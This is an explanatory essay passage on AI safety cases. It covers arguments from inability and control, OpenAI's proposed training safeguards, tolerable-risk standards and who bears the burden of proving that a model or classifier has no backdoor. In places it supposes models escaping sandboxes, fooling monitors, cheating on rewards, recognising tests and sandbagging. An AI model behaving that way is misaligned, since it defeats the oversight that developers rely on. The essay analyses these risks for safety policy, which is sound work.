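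In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from inability still rests on a universal claim. Arguments from control can combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape, a 1% chance that the attempt gets through the sandbox and a 5% chance that the monitor misses it. If these events are independent, the risk of an undetected escape is 5 in 100,000. But a model that can get through the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get through, the risk is ten times as high.

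On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover three areas:

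- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and block a run if the model recognises tests too often.
- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and close any gaps.
- **Monitoring.** They should watch the agents live and keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody confirms an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

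The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. But the managers who can veto a training run work for the company that wants to finish it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, also doubts that an outside auditor would have much to audit yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or refute.

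### Is a tolerable risk enough?

Many engineers would say that absence is the wrong standard. Nobody proves that a bridge or a medicine has no hidden flaw. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers ask whether using a system poses an unacceptable risk of harm under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes the same approach by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

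For the bank, this is mostly right. If a scan has lowered the bank's estimate of the probability of a backdoor to 0.6%, and a backdoor would cost it $100 million, the expected loss is $600,000. The bank might accept that for a classifier that saves it several million. Without learning anything more about the classifier, it could also cap the total it lends without human review, so that a backdoor could cost it at most $5 million. The expected loss would then be at most $30,000.

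But the failure rate on honest applications is the wrong number to compare with the bank's tolerance if Snoogle has customers who can trigger the flaw. Long notes that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use, not from adversaries. When there is an adversary, the risk depends on how likely it is that a flaw exists, whether someone can find or trigger it, and how much damage they could do.

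Irreversible catastrophes are also different because they leave no chance to learn from them. After a bridge collapses, engineers can find out why and build better ones, so accepting a small risk on each bridge need not lead to ever more collapses. But a 1% risk of irreversible catastrophe each year, which might seem tolerable, adds up to about 39% over 50 years. OpenAI's framework gives priority to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". However, it also requires that a risk be measurable, and in 2025 it still listed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as research topics that did not yet meet all its criteria. If Cotra is right about how poorly anyone can measure the risk of losing control, a rule about tolerable risk is hard to apply to that risk, where it matters most.

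### Who has to prove it?

When neither side can prove whether a flaw exists, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, Nvidia could keep selling the chip if China had to prove that the suspected flaw existed, but not if Nvidia had to prove that it didn't.

Either rule makes mistakes. If the buyer has to find the backdoor, dishonest makers with well-hidden backdoors will sell their products. If the maker has to prove there is none, honest makers will lose sales too, because they cannot prove it either. Let $q$ be the probability of a backdoor, $L$ the loss from accepting a product that has one and $B$ the benefit of accepting a clean one. Accepting the product is worthwhile on average if

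$$(1-q)B > qL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If the buyer thinks there is a 5% chance of a backdoor, they should accept the product only if the harm from a backdoor would be less than 19 times the benefit of a clean product. A scan that finds nothing raises this limit to about 166 times if it lowers the chance to 0.6%, but only to about 25 times if it lowers the chance to 3.9%. So for a product that could do enormous damage, the burden of proof should usually fall on the maker.

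Putting the burden on makers also gives them a reason to build products that are easier to check. A maker that can sell only what it can justify may offer a small decision tree, a form with fewer inputs or a verifiable record of the training run. But the standard has to be achievable, and makers of large language models could not meet a demand for proof.

OpenAI has moved towards accepting the burden. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. In November it proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor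 a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, since a company that accepts the burden alone can fall behind rivals that don't.
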